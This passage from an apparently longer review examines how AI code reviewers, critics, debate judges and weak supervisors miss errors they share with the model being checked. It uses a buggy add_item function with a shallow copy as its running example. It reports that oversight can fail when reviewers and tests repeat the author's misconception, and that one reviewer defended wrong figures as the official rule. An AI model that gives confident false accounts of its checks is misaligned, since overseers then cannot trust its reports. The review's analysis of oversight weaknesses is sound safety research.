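Extra computation helped most when the reviewer started at low effort, where Opus approved 18 of the 90 patches without any recorded reasoning. Beyond medium effort, giving Opus more computation gained almost nothing, and adding a second model was a better use of it. Repeating the Opus review would probably have helped less, because when Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 patches again at high effort, it gave the same verdict every time.

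The advantage of adding Haiku is only five patches, and a few more false alarms could outweigh it in a project where most patches are correct. The combined reviewers would still accept 21 of the 55 wrong patches.

A reviewer's accuracy seems to matter more than using a different model from the author, and extra effort is often the cheapest way to improve accuracy. In Song's experiment, the choice of outside model made more difference than whether to use one. With the original request, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lightest reviewer, scored 24.0, while GPT-5.4 scored 32.3 and Claude scored 28.6 reviewing its own work. Stronger models also raised fewer false alarms in Farrag's study. Opus rejected 3.8% of the programs labelled as correct after the first checks, compared with 18.6% for Haiku.

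Gorbett and colleagues' attempt to find shared errors supports the same conclusion. They trained a detector to pick out false claims among those two models had both accepted. It ranked a false claim above a true one about 82% of the time. Probes trained only to distinguish true claims from false ones did better, at about 90%, and combining information from both models worked no better than using the better model alone.

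A team should therefore start with the most accurate reviewer it can afford, set to do a reasonable amount of checking. A second model is worth adding if it is nearly as accurate and the team has found that it catches different errors in the team's own code. A different brand is weak evidence that a model will catch different errors.

### Aliasing, mutation and boundary bugs

None of these studies reports how well AI reviewers detect aliasing, mutation or boundary bugs. Song's categories include factual errors and missing functions. Shen and colleagues sorted the reviewers' complaints into types such as logic, interfaces and missing checks. Jin and Chen's bug labels include misused values and misused operators, but the operator label would cover both a boundary bug, such as `<` instead of `<=`, and an arithmetic bug, such as `+` instead of `-`.

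In Jin and Chen's study, 553 of the models' 4,190 explanations for rejecting code labelled as correct, or 13%, cited a boundary error. Some of these errors may have been real. When Farrag examined the programs that newer models had rejected, 39 more proved defective, and 22 of those failed only at a numeric limit, such as the largest integer that Java can store.

There is no count, even an indirect one, of aliasing and mutation mistakes. Leading models answer short questions about shared lists correctly, so they would probably spot `[[0] * 3] * 2` in a small function. The Django results give less reason to expect them to spot the problem when the second name for a list is in another file.

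## What do shared errors imply for scalable oversight?

AI developers use reviewers' verdicts on patches to train models, so an error that both the author and the reviewer overlook can spread to code the models write later. The function below has such an error.

```python
def add_item(order, item):
    updated = order.copy()
    updated["items"].append(item)
    return updated
```

The function should return a new order with one more item and leave the old order unchanged. `order.copy()` creates a new dictionary, but both dictionaries hold the same list of items, so the new item appears in the old order too. The word `copy` makes it look as though the author has already dealt with aliasing. Suppose the model that wrote the function and whoever judges it both overlook the shared list.

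### Human feedback

The simplest method is RLHF, which trains a model on people's ratings, usually through a second model that learns to predict them. It works to the extent that raters notice the errors the model tends to make. If most raters think `copy()` copies everything, training will reward `add_item` and the model will write more code like it, as with the earlier false belief about `range`.

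### Critics that help a human judge

OpenAI tried to help its raters with a critic, a model that comments on another model's answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and training rewarded the kind they preferred. Knowing where the bug was helped them tell a useful critique from one that merely sounded good. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

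The researchers tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on natural ones, which were ChatGPT errors that a rater had already noticed. For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed the same code. They could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in over 80% of comparisons on inserted bugs and 63% on natural bugs. But CriticGPT made more trivial complaints and reported more nonexistent bugs. Contractors who edited its comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms.

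McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower scores mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in specialist knowledge, such as how a particular Python library works, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They do not list false beliefs about the language itself.

We can learn little from either set of bugs about errors that author and judge both overlook, because people wrote all the inserted bugs and had already caught all the natural ones. A further experiment came closer by having CriticGPT look for problems in ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. Most of these answers were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, second raters who saw its critique marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for second raters without a critique. Some of this difference arose because CriticGPT had picked the suspicious answers, but first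 raters were evidently missing errors that a critic could find.

For `add_item`, a critic only needs to point out that the two orders share a list, which the human judge can confirm in a minute. If the critic also misses this, the judge sees a clean review and may become more confident in the code. CriticGPT and the versions of ChatGPT in the experiments started from the same partly trained model, so they probably share some blind spots.

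OpenAI later built a reviewer for everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that access to the whole project and the ability to run code made it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. They also chose to have it make fewer, more reliable comments, because engineers stop using a noisy tool. The value of a comment, in their formula, is

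P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose an uncaught bug wastes an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment is then worth making only if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. A reviewer that puts the chance that the shared list is a bug at 20% should say nothing, so a review without comments can still come from a reviewer that suspected a bug.

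The reviewer uses the same underlying model as Codex, the coding agent whose work it often checks. Authors changed their code after 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% on human changes. When the researchers reduced the reviewer's computing budget, its detection of known bugs also fell faster on Codex's code. Shared blind spots would explain both results, but so would Codex's bugs being harder for any reviewer to find. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer about equally effective on Codex's code and human code. The known bugs were ones that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so bugs that everyone overlooked were missing here as well.

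### Debate

In the original proposal for debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, where one model defends its answer unopposed. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges did worse under consultancy than under debate in experiments where the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. In many of those experiments, a debater could help just by quoting the text under discussion, which the judge had not seen, but a judge of code can normally see the whole program.

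*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on 976 programming-contest problems. A model wrote a solution, the same model acting as critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The gains below are in points of macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores on correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge itself worked through the problem, in samples of its correct verdicts.

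| Author and critic | Judge | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122b | Qwen3.5 35b | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss 120b | gpt-oss 20b | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35b | Qwen3 4b | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Only the first gain was statistically significant, and it fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference. This explanation of when debate helps is still tentative because it rests on only three pairings on code and two on logic puzzles, both of which showed gains.

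Debate can fail if the author and the critic overlook the same thing. In this version, a critic that misses the shared list will agree that `add_item` is correct, and the judge will hear two opinions that the buggy code works. Forcing the critic to object would not help much, since it might object to something else.

But a judge's false belief may not matter if the critic finds the bug. The critic can suggest adding ink to an order that contains a pen, then checking the old order. A judge who works through this can reach the right verdict despite starting with the wrong idea about `copy()`.

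### Training on a weaker supervisor's labels

In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model labels examples, such as by marking functions correct or buggy, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The stronger model (the student) can end up more accurate than the weaker one (the supervisor). In an example from Goel and colleagues, a student with 60% accuracy learns from a supervisor with 70% accuracy and reaches 75%. They attribute such gains to complementary knowledge, meaning that each model can correctly label some examples that the other cannot.

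A student model should be more likely to learn the supervisor's misconceptions than its random slips. Suppose the supervisor labels 1,000 functions that all have the shared-list bug. If it mislabels 200 of them at random, nothing in the code predicts which ones, so the student matches the labels best by calling all 1,000 buggy. If it mislabels 900 because it treats `copy()` as copying the inner list, the student can match the labels best by learning the same false rule.

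Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a more general result for simple students, such as linear models. In the basic case,

student's error = error with perfect labels + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent.

The student filters out the rest. In one example, supervisors with the same average squared error of 5 leave the student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in another. A supervisor's accuracy therefore poorly predicts the errors a student will inherit from it.

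Comparing supervisors cannot reveal an error they all share. If three supervisors label a buggy `add_item` correct, their labels are the same as if it had no bug. Collecting more unlabelled code does not help, and detecting the error requires some labels from a source known to be right.

There are ways to limit the copying. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes using a small set of correct labels to train a filter that discards the supervisor's less reliable labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found in a simplified setting that a student with plenty of data corrects bad labels early in training but can get worse again if trained for too long.

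Researchers usually measure success by the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60, the student 70, and a student trained on correct labels 80, the student has recovered half the gap, which gives a score of 0.5. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* compares how far people and Claude agents could raise this score for two small Qwen models. On a chat dataset, the people reached 0.23 and the agents 0.97. The agents' best method reached 0.47 on coding tasks, but it brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on the larger Claude Sonnet 4.

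We cannot tell from a score of 0.47 which errors the student copied. It could have corrected most of its supervisor's slips and still learned every misconception. To find out, researchers would need to give the supervisor a known misconception about aliasing, then test the student for it.

### Running the code instead of reading it

A program's behaviour does not depend on what anyone believes about `copy()`, so running it can expose a mistake that every reader shares. In this test, each `assert` line stops the program if its condition is false:

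```python
old = {"id": 7, "items": ["pen"]}
new = add_item(old, "ink")
assert new["items"] == ["pen", "ink"]
assert old["items"] == ["pen"]
```

The first assertion passes and the second fails. The tester does not need to know how `copy()` works, only that the old order should stay the same. A test that checked only the returned order would miss the bug.

Property-based testing replaces hand-picked examples with a general rule and many generated inputs. The rule here is that adding an item never changes the original order:

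```python
import copy, random

for _ in range(100):
    count = random.randint(0, 5)
    order = {"id": 7, "items": ["pen"] * count}
    saved = copy.deepcopy(order)
    add_item(order, "ink")
    assert order == saved
```

`deepcopy` copies the inner list as well, so this test fails in the first round. Generating many inputs matters more for boundary errors. For example, the search function shown earlier, which missed a word at the end of the text, would soon fail on random texts.

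A programming language can also prevent some of these bugs. In Python, if the programmer stores the items in a tuple, which cannot change, the `append` line causes an error and the programmer has to build a new tuple instead. In Rust, if a function receives an ordinary read-only reference to an order and tries to append to its list, the compiler rejects the code before the program runs. Programmers can opt out of some of these restrictions, and none of them prevents mistakes such as writing `<` instead of `<=`.

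| Check | Aliasing and mutation | Off-by-one errors |
|---|---|---|
| Running a few examples | Caught if someone inspects the data that should not change | Caught if an example reaches the boundary |
| Property-based tests | Caught if a rule covers that data | Often caught, if the inputs include the boundary |
| Written specification | Helps if it lists what must stay the same | Helps if it states whether the limit counts |
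| Limits on changing shared data | Many caught before or as soon as the code runs | Hardly any caught |

### How much a test result helps a weak reviewer

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix issues in Python projects. Of these, 101 failed the official tests, most often because they left something out. In one failed attempt, the agent had to make Django reject any value other than `True` or `False` for a certain query. It wrote a check based on `not in (True, False)` and added its own test, but the check still let the number 1 through because Python treats 1 as equal to `True`.

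The researchers gave six older or smaller models organised notes on each attempt, then added the official test results. The table covers three of these models on 122 attempts.

| Reviewer | Wrong attempts caught, notes only | With test results | Correct attempts rejected, notes only | With test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8b | 70% | 98% | 75% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235b | 28% | 90% | 19% | 0% |
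| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 100% | 62% | 0% |

These gains are less impressive than they look because the same official tests determined which attempts counted as wrong, so the reviewers had in effect received the answer. Still, the results show that even a small model can usually act on a decisive test result, whereas all six reviewers made many errors when they had only the notes.

A team reviewing new code has no official tests, so Guo and colleagues also had a model write some. They kept a test only if it failed on the project before the agent's change, which showed that it detected the missing behaviour. Rejecting an attempt because such a test still failed after the change was right 82% of the time, but accepting one because the test passed was right only 30% of the time. About 26% of all attempts were acceptable, so a pass was hardly informative, although that share may have been different among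 the attempts that reached this stage.

### When the tests repeat the mistake

The property-based test for `add_item` would have missed the bug if the tester had written `saved = order.copy()`, because the saved order would have shared its list with the original. Both orders would have gained the ink, so they would have matched and the test would have passed every time. Someone who doesn't know that `copy()` leaves the inner list shared could easily write both the bug and this test.

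Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often tests written by models catch faults in code written by models. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write solutions to short Python tasks. They kept faulty programs that ran without crashing, favouring those whose faults were hardest to detect, and asked the models to write tests.

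Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation as the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% when it started afresh with only the task description. Asking the model to reason step by step or to verify its tests did not make up for having seen the code.

Tests written without seeing the code were no more numerous and did not consistently run more of the program. In many cases they triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently than tests written with the code in view. The likely explanation is that models that had seen the code wrote down the wrong expected result more often. For `add_item`, such a test would call the function, look at the old order, and assert that it should now contain the ink.

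The 11-point difference measures only the effect of seeing the faulty code, so it leaves out other errors that the code and tests share. A model that misunderstands a task may do so again in a fresh conversation, which could be one reason even the separate tests missed three quarters of the faults. The researchers did not try having a different model write the tests. They also selected difficult faults, so these detection rates are too low for bugs in general.

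Tests can still miss faults when the test writer knows which inputs trigger them. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), tests of model-written code caught at most about 30% of the faults, even when the test writer had such inputs and a description of the intended behaviour.

### Specifications as the gate

Zietsman (2026) argues in *The Specification as Quality Gate* that AI review is circular without a specification, because the reviewer can only compare the code with itself. Zietsman proposes first writing down the required behaviour as examples that software can run. An example for `add_item` might be "Given an order with a pen, when I add ink, then the old order still contains only the pen." Automatic checks would determine whether the code behaves correctly, and AI reviewers would look at its structure.

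To test the argument, Zietsman planted bugs that broke the conventions of particular industries. One function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Claude missed the swap in all five attempts and defended the wrong figures as the official rule, while Gemini caught it every time. Another function broke a rule about which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis, and four AI reviewers missed it in all 20 attempts. The runnable examples caught every bug, but Zietsman had written them with those bugs in mind, so the test strongly favored specifications.

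An accident in an earlier run is more informative. Comments in the code stated the industry conventions, and Claude checked the code against them, so Zietsman had to remove the comments to make the test work. A specification can therefore also help a reviewer who only reads the code. Much of the value seems to come from writing the rule down, regardless of who or what checks it.

The agents' circle mistake in the missile experiment shows one limit to this approach. The specification was clear about the circle, but clear wording stops a bug only if someone turns it into an example that exposes the bug. A suitable obtuse triangle would have exposed this one, but the person writing the examples has to think of it.

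Ambiguity, a common source of shared faults in the early experiments, is harder to deal with. The instruction "Return the order with the item added" leaves unclear whether the old order may change. If the author and the test writer both assume it may, `add_item` passes every check. Separate authors can make that assumption independently, so a different model or a fresh conversation offers limited protection. Zietsman accepts that no automatic check can catch a wrong specification and leaves that job to users.

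*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) points out that most oversight methods evaluate a model's output and do little to establish beforehand what the user wants. For `add_item`, it would be enough to ask the customer whether the original order should stay unchanged. If the customer says yes, that answer becomes the second assertion in the test. The customer can answer without knowing anything about aliasing.
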